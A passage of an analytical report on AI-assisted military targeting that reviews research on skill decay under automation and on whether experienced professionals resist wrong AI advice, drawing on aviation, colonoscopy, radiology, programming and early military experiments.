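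Bainbridge argued that people recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and that they build it up by acting and seeing the results. An operator who takes control after months of watching may therefore be slow and clumsy, however good they once were. She also noticed that many of the people supervising automated plants at the time had previously run them by hand, so the plants relied on skills that the next generation of operators would not have. She concluded that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice.

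Difficult cases can be harder to notice in targeting than in a plant, where an alarm often alerts the operator that something is wrong. Suppose that Maven labels 500 military sites correctly and then labels a fuel depot that the enemy brigade left a month ago. The yellow box around the depot looks the same as the other 500, so the reviewer has to recognise the difficult case unprompted.

Whether people lose skills depends on whether routine work builds the skill that hard cases need. Cukor estimated that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data. If they were mostly copying coordinates between screens, they lose nothing by giving that up. But some of them may also have been learning which roads the brigade's tankers use and which lorries belong to the town. In that case, software that gathers the data also removes the practice that would have helped them with the depot.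 Bainbridge's argument can't settle this, because the answer depends on what staff were doing in those hours.

### How unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, is the main meta-analysis of skill decay and combines results from 53 articles. People had lost almost nothing immediately after training, but after more than a year without using the skill, their average performance was 1.4 standard deviations lower. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person then scored lower than about 92 percent of people had at the end of training.

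Physical skills lasted better than cognitive ones, and skills for tasks that reward speed lasted better than skills for tasks that reward accuracy. This is a concern for targeting, which is mostly cognitive work that has to be accurate. But the figures are for skills that people had stopped using completely and, in most cases, had only recently learned. An estimator who checks software output every day still thinks about buildings and the people in them, and skills built over ten years probably fade more slowly than those learned in a week's course.

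The Joint Chiefs' rule that estimators must recertify after 12 months without making an estimate fits this research well, but it was designed for people who stop making estimates. If approving an estimate that software had filled in counted as making one, an estimator could go for years without practising and never trigger the rule.

Stephen Casner and colleagues studied people who still did their job with help from automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), they put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varied how much automation the pilots could use, and graded their flying. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Some lost track of their position without a map display, struggled to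 decide which navigational step came next, or failed to recognise that an instrument had broken. Pilots' performance on these tasks was related to how much their minds wandered while the automation was flying.

This looks like a loss of cognitive skill. Everyone flew set scenarios, so a change in the cases probably doesn't explain the result, and pilots who know they are being graded have good reason to try. But Casner and colleagues had no scores for the same pilots from before they began relying on automation, so some may never have been good at these tasks. The reassuring result for hand-flying isn't settled either. In a 2016 study, *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann found that pilots' manual skills suffered when they had little recent practice.

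### Doctors who went back to working unaided

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software analyzes the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth. Searching video for growths is more like an imagery analyst's work than most medical tasks are. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

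*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, 1,443 in total. The 19 doctors had an average of more than 27 years' experience. Their unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, from 28.4 to 22.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 points).

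Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over 27 years. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when it is off. Those would be lapses in effort or attention, which doctors might recover from quickly. An eye-tracking study that other doctors cited in response gives this some support. It found that doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when the software was on.

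A change in the mix of patients is also a serious possible explanation. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they didn't know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also points out that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The doctors may have hurried because they had so many more patients to see.

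Lost skill may not be the full explanation. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, compared with 28.4 percent before they had any software. This difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Still, if lost skill were the only cause, one might expect the software to make up for more of it. Different patients or a heavier workload would lower detection rates both with and without the software.

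The Polish decline is therefore a warning, but nobody yet knows how much of it was lost skill. Replying to letters about the study, three of its researchers called it hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later Norwegian study, followed 13 doctors before they had the software, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the levels in the table are not directly comparable between countries.

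| Study and group | Unaided detection before AI | Unaided detection after using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant, and the apparent improvement among the less experienced doctors almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The doctors with the lowest detection rates did few of the later examinations, which raised the group's overall rate. While the software was on, the less experienced doctors' rate had risen to 39.5 percent. They seem to have benefited from the tool without learning from it or coming to depend on it.

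This trial is better designed to measure skill loss because it follows the same doctors through all three phases. But it is small, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after they stopped using the software. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The trial therefore makes a large loss less likely but doesn't rule it out.

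A Japanese study found similar results. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years after it installed adenoma-detection software in half its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 examinations, matching patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. Unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas before the software was installed kept improving. The study was not randomised and excluded examinations by novices.

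Its detection rate may also hide a problem. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and only 16 in the equally large group with it. They suspect that the software's boxes draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers consider unmeasured differences between patients more likely, because the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across and would have been hard to miss. If Henry and East are right, doctors using the software missed cancers because they looked in the wrong places, not because they had lost skill or tried less hard.

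In Poland and Japan, the doctors kept doing many examinations without AI, and in Norway they returned to unaided work after a limited period. Because all three studies cover experts who alternated between working with and without a tool, they can't show what happens to experts who stop working unaided for years, a situation that may be closer to the future of a targeting cell.

### People who learn with the tool

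The best evidence on newcomers is a randomised experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), run through a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none had used. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and could read instructions and search the web. Half also had an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

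The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percent of the total. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17 percent, and Anthropic's summary reports average scores of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without. The AI group was not significantly faster, because some people spent many minutes writing questions to the AI. The largest gap was on debugging, or finding what is wrong with code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and probably learned from fixing them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one.

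Nobody in this experiment lost a skill, because nobody had it to begin with. The AI group failed to acquire one. Random assignment and identical tasks make a difference in cases an unlikely explanation. Lower effort probably did play a part, as the reason the learning didn't happen. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter a great deal:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
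|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

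These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so the better programmers may simply have asked better questions. The experiment also lasted about an hour, and the instructions to work as fast as possible gave people little reason to learn the library. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and helped only when someone typed a request. Shen and Tamkin expect that people would learn even less from AI agents that do more of the work by themselves.

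A study of trainee doctors points in the opposite direction. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI colonoscopy software and three who had trained without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 unaided examinations after training, those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients, and the others in 30.3 percent. Although the study covered 6,000 patients, it had only three doctors in each group, so one or two unusually careful people could account for the whole difference.

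If both results are right, the difference may lie in what the tool leaves the learner to do. Colonoscopy software points to a spot on the screen, but the trainee still has to decide whether it is a growth, and a laboratory later examines what they removed. The programming assistant could supply a finished answer that the learner never had to understand. If this explanation is correct, an analyst who gets a yellow box and has to study the image before accepting it may learn more than one who receives a complete target folder. Nobody has tested this idea directly, but it fits the finding that programmers who asked for explanations did well on the quiz.

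People don't seem to become dependent on a tool immediately. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research by Kreitmeir and Raschky on Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, using data on 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub. After losing access, less experienced programmers worked faster and their code improved, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks. But ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, so few people can have relied on it for long, and finished code is at best an indirect measure of skill.

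Such measurements are easy to get wrong. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compared students' marks on assignments where AI was available with their marks in supervised exams without it. The assignment marks were much higher, but the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and how much was at stake, so the researchers couldn't attribute the gap to AI. An army that compared a cell's output on Maven with its analysts' exam scores would have the same problem. It would need to give the same people comparable unaided tests over several years, and ideally also test a similar group who did not use the software.

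### Which targeting skills are at risk

None of these researchers tested targeting specialists, so applying their results to targeting is a matter of judgement. The Pentagon may not be collecting the missing data either. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports little evidence that the Pentagon is monitoring how AI tools affect their users. A former senior military official who worked on deploying AI in combat suggested that the pace and urgency might be the reason.

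The colonoscopy evidence applies best to reading imagery. An analyst who spends the day accepting or rejecting the software's boxes still practises recognising a tanker truck, but no longer practises searching a whole image for something the software missed. The Norwegian and Japanese results give some reason to think that veterans would keep that ability if they regularly searched without boxes. They would probably also need to find out when they were wrong. Doctors get laboratory results on the growths they remove, but an analyst may never learn what was under a camouflage net.

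Reading a map is closer to what Casner's pilots did. They had trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, and staff who are used to seeing everything on Maven's single map might have similar trouble if it failed. A unit could test this fairly easily by turning the map off during an exercise.

Weapon matching seems safer for now. Weaponeers have long left much of the calculation to computer models. Maven ranks the aircraft but leaves the choice of bomb to people, so they still practise making it. If future software also recommended the bomb and fuze, the skill-decay research would predict a noticeable loss of skill, because this is cognitive work in which accuracy matters more than speed.

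In collateral damage estimation, the arithmetic is easy to relearn, but the ability to notice a wrong population figure is at risk. For example, a daytime figure may be wrong because fighting is keeping everyone at home. A beginner who is given a completed worksheet may never make the mistake of using a wrong figure, and so never learn to look for one. Similarly, the programmers with AI met fewer errors, and they trailed the others most on the debugging questions.

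Where estimators get no feedback on their estimates, though, handing the work to software would destroy less skill than one might fear, only because they weren't developing that skill under the old system.

Losing the ability to doubt a source is the most worrying case. Casner's pilots struggled to recognise failed instruments, and programmers who had learned with AI were weakest at working out why code was wrong. Both tasks involve noticing that something plausible is mistaken, as a reviewer must with the label on the abandoned depot. The two studies are small and concern very different jobs, so this is a reasonable worry but not an established finding. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Defense One that the step-by-step style of language models may also discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them spot rare exceptions.

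The Kabul strike shows that people also failed to doubt their sources before AI arrived. Armed forces may need to teach people to question sources better than they did before, as well as protect whatever skill exists. Separate experiments have tested whether experienced people are better at rejecting wrong advice from a machine.

### When losing a skill does no harm

Some skills fade because nobody needs them any more, and it would be wasteful to preserve them all. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and give their attention to something else. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study it discusses. A doctor who spends less effort scanning each frame might spend more on reaching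 the bowel's blind spots or deciding what to do about a growth.

The benefits of a tool can be substantial. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a large randomised study in US veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at the 42 facilities that received the software, and fell slightly at 97 that did not. Jason Dominitz, who led the research, compares the tool to a car's back-up camera, which may prevent accidents but may also make drivers depend on it and have more accidents without it. The researchers didn't measure how well the doctors could work without the software, so the study doesn't show whether the doctors lost any skill.

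A rough calculation shows when a tool's benefit outweighs the loss of skill. Suppose the tool raises detection by 4 percentage points when it is on, and lost skill lowers it by 6 points when the tool is off. These figures are close to the US gain and the Polish fall, although nobody has measured both in the same group of doctors. If the tool is on for a share *p* of the time, average detection rises when 4*p* > 6(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 60 percent. At 95 percent, the average gain is 3.5 points. On these numbers, a hospital with reliable equipment should accept the loss of skill.

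The calculation is less reassuring for an armed force because it gives every case equal weight. Hospital equipment fails more or less at random, but an enemy tries to jam networks when an attack is about to begin, so the 5 percent of the time without the tool could include the most important decisions of the war.

van de Sande and colleagues argue that reallocating skill becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve what people need if the automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading". The last of these is the hardest condition for targeting to meet. Growths in the bowel don't try to deceive the software, but an enemy brigade has good reason to leave a few decoy trucks at an empty depot. A tool's record in exercises may therefore overstate how reliable it will be in war.

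In Just Security's *AI’s Hidden National Security Cost*, a former US deputy assistant secretary of defense argues that the government should identify in advance which skills it can safely hand over to AI, and should protect critical thinking. "Critical thinking" is too broad to guide a targeting cell. It is more useful to ask, for each task, whether someone will need the skill to catch the tool's mistakes.

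The multiplication in a collateral damage estimate passes that test, because a calculator can check it without a network and an enemy can't change the answer. Estimators could let that skill fade and use the time to find out who lives in the flats. Identifying the depot doesn't pass, because reviewers need that skill even when the software is running normally. Software with no technical fault can still label the site a military depot a month after the brigade has left.

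## Does experience protect people from following wrong AI advice?

An analyst needs skill to recognise that an enemy brigade has abandoned a fuel depot, and confidence to trust that judgement when the AI labels the site "military fuel depot". The case for keeping experienced specialists assumes that they will recognise and reject such errors more often than newcomers.

Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can give doctors wrong advice on purpose and compare their answers with a known diagnosis. Experienced doctors generally resist wrong advice better than beginners, but they still follow a good deal of it. Their advantage seems to depend on having information about the case that the software lacks, and on getting the chance to think of it.

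### Four outcomes of advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or reject it:

| | The reviewer follows it | The reviewer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | A real military depot stays on the list | The reviewer dismisses a real depot (possible algorithm aversion) |
| The advice is wrong | A depot that now supplies a hospital stays on the list (possible automation bias) | The reviewer catches the mistake |

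Counting how often people follow the software isn't enough to judge people's performance. If the software is right 95 percent of the time, someone who approves everything without looking will be right just as often.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used two rates that avoid this problem. In the study, 46 doctors in dermatology answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer and its sources. Doctors switched to the right answer in 110 of the 171 cases (64 percent) where they had been wrong and the model was right, and kept the right answer in 31 of the 48 cases (65 percent) where they had been right and the model was wrong.

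Perfectly calibrated reliance would mean scoring 100 percent both on switching from a wrong answer when the model was right and on keeping a right answer when the model was wrong. Someone who always followed the model would score 100 percent on switching and 0 on keeping, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse. The model clearly helped the doctors overall, raising their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But that average does not show that they gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where the model contradicted it with a wrong one.

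### Beginners and experts with the same wrong advice

In the best-known comparison of experience levels, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the rest. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

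| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggested rating was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the beginners to give the correct one, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong.

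When the suggestion was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. An army that compared veterans and newcomers on everyday cases, most of which the software gets right, would therefore see little difference between them and might wrongly conclude that it didn't need the veterans.

The radiologists never rated the mammograms without advice, so nobody knows how many of the 12 difficult cases each group would have got right alone. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions against applying the figures directly to clinical practice, partly because the AI was simulated. Nearly a third of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, which is probably far more than a hospital would tolerate.

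A smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers search brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened arteries, both with and without AI software. On the scans where the software flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable without the software and only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

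Without the software, the beginners read these scans as well as the experts did, but they had trouble sticking to a correct reading when the software disagreed. This lends some support to the case for retention, because it suggests that experience gives people something that a test of unaided skill might not measure. But with only nine readers, one or two stubborn experts could account for much of the result.

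Resistance to wrong AI advice may not take a whole career to build. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes an experiment with radiology residents, who are still training in the specialty. On cancerous cases, misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents. Advanced residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation did about as well as before. If the rotation made the difference, one well-chosen posting might give a targeting analyst much of the same protection. But the advanced residents also had more general training, and the early-stage residents often misclassified cancers even with correct advice.

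In the largest of these comparisons, nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, used an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 percent when the AI was wrong, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary by Columbia DBMI, the university department where lead researcher Orson Xu works. The doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

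Xu's explanation is that experts can check the AI's reasoning against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as further evidence. If so, an analyst who knows how armies store fuel can test the claim that a site is a military depot, but a new analyst may believe it simply because it is detailed.

In all four experiments, more experienced people did better when the AI's advice was wrong. But experience can't be assigned at random, so other differences between the people may contribute to this result. For instance, older doctors may trust new software less, which would protect them from wrong advice but could also make them reject good advice.

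### Why experts still follow wrong advice

Researchers found the same problem in aviation in the 1990s, when the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated cockpits with unreliable automated aids. The pilots made errors of omission, missing problems that the aids failed to report, and errors of commission, acting on an aid's false information although other instruments contradicted it. Some later remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, though those who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

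Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention, that this happens to experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. The later imaging experiments also show that experience can affect how often people go wrong, though it doesn't make them immune.

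Expertise fails partly because experts can't recognise what they have barely looked at. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study of cases where the AI failed to flag a cancer. The typical radiologist's sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, dropped from 71 to 39 percent, and radiologists looked at the cancers less often and for less time. A targeting specialist could likewise miss a clinic that the software hasn't marked.

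Doctors also deferred more to the AI when Xu's team showed them its suggestion before they had formed their own view, and showing an explanation first had a particularly strong effect. Maven's analysts see the software's label first too, so their work resembles the arrangement in which experienced doctors deferred to the AI most.

Evidence that seems to support a wrong answer can also mislead an expert. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the doctors judged whether the sources on the screen supported the model's answer. When they saw no support for a wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported it, they did so in only 8 of 23. Some doctors may have found the sources convincing because they had already started to believe the answer. Either way, asking analysts to check the evidence behind a label will help only if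 they can recognise evidence that looks relevant but isn't.

Professional experience is also less useful when the case is new to everyone. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave 105 doctors, with an average of 13 years' experience, 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classed half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, whatever their label. The doctors learned each patient's outcome immediately after deciding whether to treat them, but they generally kept trusting the labels. The researchers had earlier found the same pattern among ordinary internet users.

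People who act on a wrong label can produce results that seem to confirm it. Suppose a doctor gives a drug to 25 of 30 patients labelled "sensitive" to it and to 15 of 30 others. On average, 18.5 of the labelled patients will recover, compared with 13.5 of the others. The whole difference comes from who received the drug.

Analysts in a targeting cell could fool themselves in a similar way. If they search closely only where the software has flagged something, they will find most of their targets there and may conclude that the software is good at locating them.

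The doctors in that experiment had plenty of medical experience, but none of it was relevant to an invented disease. They could check the labels only against the outcomes, and they didn't do this well. This suggests that knowing the subject is what protects people from following wrong advice, and that general professional training helps less than one might hope. A specialist who has spent ten years studying one country's army may therefore be less useful as a reviewer in a war somewhere else.

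### Cognitive surrender

People without special expertise often adopt an AI's answer without evaluating it. Shaw and Nave (2026) call this "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which reports three experiments with 1,372 people.

The participants solved short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

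In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. People with access to it got 71.0 percent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 percent right when its answer was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its correct answers 93 percent of the time and its wrong answers 80 percent of the time. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong.

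The 80 percent figure exaggerates the harm, because many people would have thought of the chatbot's wrong answers anyway, and more than half of answers were wrong even without the chatbot. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a fairer measure.

Working conditions changed the results a good deal. When Shaw and Nave paid people for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right, people rejected 42 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 20 percent otherwise. Among regular users of the chatbot, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy on puzzles with wrong advice from 20 percent to 12 percent.

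Under the time limit, people who rejected wrong advice were more likely to reach another wrong answer than the right one. This matters less in targeting, because a reviewer with enough doubt and authority can stop a strike on the depot without working out exactly what the site is now.

The participants were members of the public solving puzzles, and the experiments didn't compare professionals with novices. People who did better on a short intelligence test, or who enjoyed hard thinking, were less likely to accept the AI's answers unchecked, while people who trusted AI more were more likely to. Still, the experiments show the tendency that experience has to overcome, and the effect of payment and feedback suggests that some apparent poor judgement comes from a lack of reasons to check.

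### What an expert has to know

A reviewer who catches some wrong advice may not improve the final decisions, because they may also reject correct advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. It did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

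The same researchers found a similar pattern with newer systems in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Both results can hold because a weak reviewer can improve a great deal with a good system and still do worse than the system alone.

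Neither average shows whether experts are better reviewers than novices. In the 2026 analysis, people recruited from online crowd-work sites gained less from AI than others did, but crowd work is a poor measure of inexperience. Vaccaro and colleagues don't discuss any comparison by years of practice.

A hypothetical example shows why the reviewer's knowledge matters. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. A reviewer looks at the same images and judges 80 percent of cases correctly, regardless of whether the software was right. The reviewer will object to 40 of the 50 wrong targets, but also to 190 of the 950 right ones. When the two disagree, the software is right 83 percent of the time (190 out of 230). If the reviewer's judgment always overrides the software's, accuracy falls from 95 to 80 percent.

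Another reviewer might object only when they have information the software lacks, such as a report from a local source that the brigade has left. If this reviewer objected to 30 targets and was right about 25, accuracy would rise from 95 to 97 percent, even though they would catch fewer of the errors. As software gets better at reading images, a specialist who can only read the same images adds less and less, but one who knows the town, the enemy's habits or the weaknesses of a source can still contribute.

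Vaccaro's results measure overall accuracy, which seriously limits how well they apply to targeting, where the kind of error also matters. A missed depot may be found again next week, but nobody can undo a strike on a hospital's fuel supply. Someone who cared most about civilians might gladly accept 190 lost targets to prevent 40 wrongful strikes, but a commander losing ground to an armoured brigade probably wouldn't accept that for long.

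Experts may be especially prone to rejecting good advice. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies on algorithm aversion find evidence of it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. The mammography experiment showed no sign of this. When the AI's suggestions were correct, the most experienced radiologists did at least as well as the others. An army should still record how many good recommendations its veterans reject, as well as how many bad ones they catch.

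### When mistakes become rare

The benefit of a better reviewer also depends on how often the software is wrong. The table shows invented numbers for 1,000 recommendations, on the assumption that the reviewer stops every mistake they notice.

| Wrong recommendations | Share the reviewer catches | Mistakes caught | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| 50 | 40% | 20 | 30 |
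| 5 | 80% | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 40% | 2 | 3 |

Replacing a reviewer who catches 40 percent of mistakes with one who catches 80 percent prevents 20 more wrongful strikes when there are 50 mistakes, and 2 more when there are 5.

As mistakes become rarer, the reviewer will probably catch fewer than 80 percent of them. With 5 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, the reviewer will typically approve about 200 good ones for every bad one. Approving becomes a habit, and other work competes for the reviewer's attention. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency under these conditions.

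The reviewer's objections also become less credible as the AI makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 recommendations and wrongly objects to 4 percent of the good ones. If the AI makes 50 mistakes and the reviewer catches 40, there are also 38 false alarms, so about half of the objections are right. If the AI makes only 5 mistakes and the reviewer catches 4, there are about 40 false alarms, and only one objection in 11 is right. The reviewer is just as skilled in both cases, but a colonel who has seen ten false alarms may go ahead despite the next objection.

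The mistakes that remain are also likely to be harder to catch. Developers can fix obvious ones, such as software that confuses a school bus with a missile launcher. They will have more trouble when an abandoned depot looks exactly like a working one, and so will a reviewer who sees the same picture.

Better software can still be safer overall. If the number of mistakes falls from 50 to 5 and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 80 to 40 percent, 3 mistakes get through instead of 10. Even with no reviewer, only 5 would get through. But this assumes the number of recommendations stays the same. If a force responds to better software by processing 10,000 targets instead of 1,000, the software makes 50 mistakes again, and a reviewer who catches 40 percent of them lets 30 through.

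One medical trial gives some grounds for optimism about rare mistakes. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with the help of an AI that was wrong in 120 of them (2.3 percent). Only 12 diagnoses met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer, while 477 went from wrong without the AI to right with it. The pathologists therefore did not simply accept every AI answer. But they were in a trial and had good reason to be careful with every slide, so a targeting cell tired from several night shifts might not do as well.

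### Knowing the job and knowing the software

A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gives a reason to doubt that an army could replace experience with a course on how AI goes wrong. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

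| Measure | Recommendations without planted errors | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The averages for the doctors who were given some wrong advice include three cases with sound advice. If those doctors did as well with sound advice as the other group did, they got the leading diagnosis right in about 62 percent of the cases with wrong advice.

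This kind of training is evidently not enough to stop people from following bad advice. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor had received it. A fair test would compare trained and untrained doctors, ideally with both beginners and experts in each group.

The evidence that expertise in the task protects people from following wrong AI advice is better than the evidence that knowledge of AI does. The experiments on mammograms, aneurysms, breast imaging and skin conditions all compared people with more and less experience, and the more experienced people resisted wrong advice better in each one. The numbers are often small and the protection is incomplete, but the Pakistani trial didn't compare people with more and less knowledge of AI at all.

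The two kinds of knowledge may work best together. A specialist who understands that the software recognises tankers by their shape, but can't determine who owns them, knows which part of the label to doubt. They still need to know what a civilian fuel delivery looks like. An army that replaced its specialists with newcomers trained on an AI course would lose the protection that has more evidence behind it. Researchers have begun to test whether this also holds for soldiers, in experiments at West Point and in Israel.

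## What do experiments with military personnel show?

Researchers have given deliberately wrong AI advice to doctors far more often than to soldiers. The few military experiments had more encouraging results. Cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, followed wrong AI advice less often than civilians of about the same age. Israeli personnel were more reluctant to approve a strike when the information came from software than from an intelligence officer. Australian trainee officers seemed to ignore AI labels.

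These results are evidence against the common assumption that military staff will approve whatever the software recommends. They are much weaker evidence about targeting specialists, because two of the three groups were trainees and no participants had to work through hundreds of targets while a commander waited for the answer.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

The West Point experiment used a task that the political scientists Horowitz and Kahn had designed for the general public in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They tested about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft and learned after each one whether they were right.

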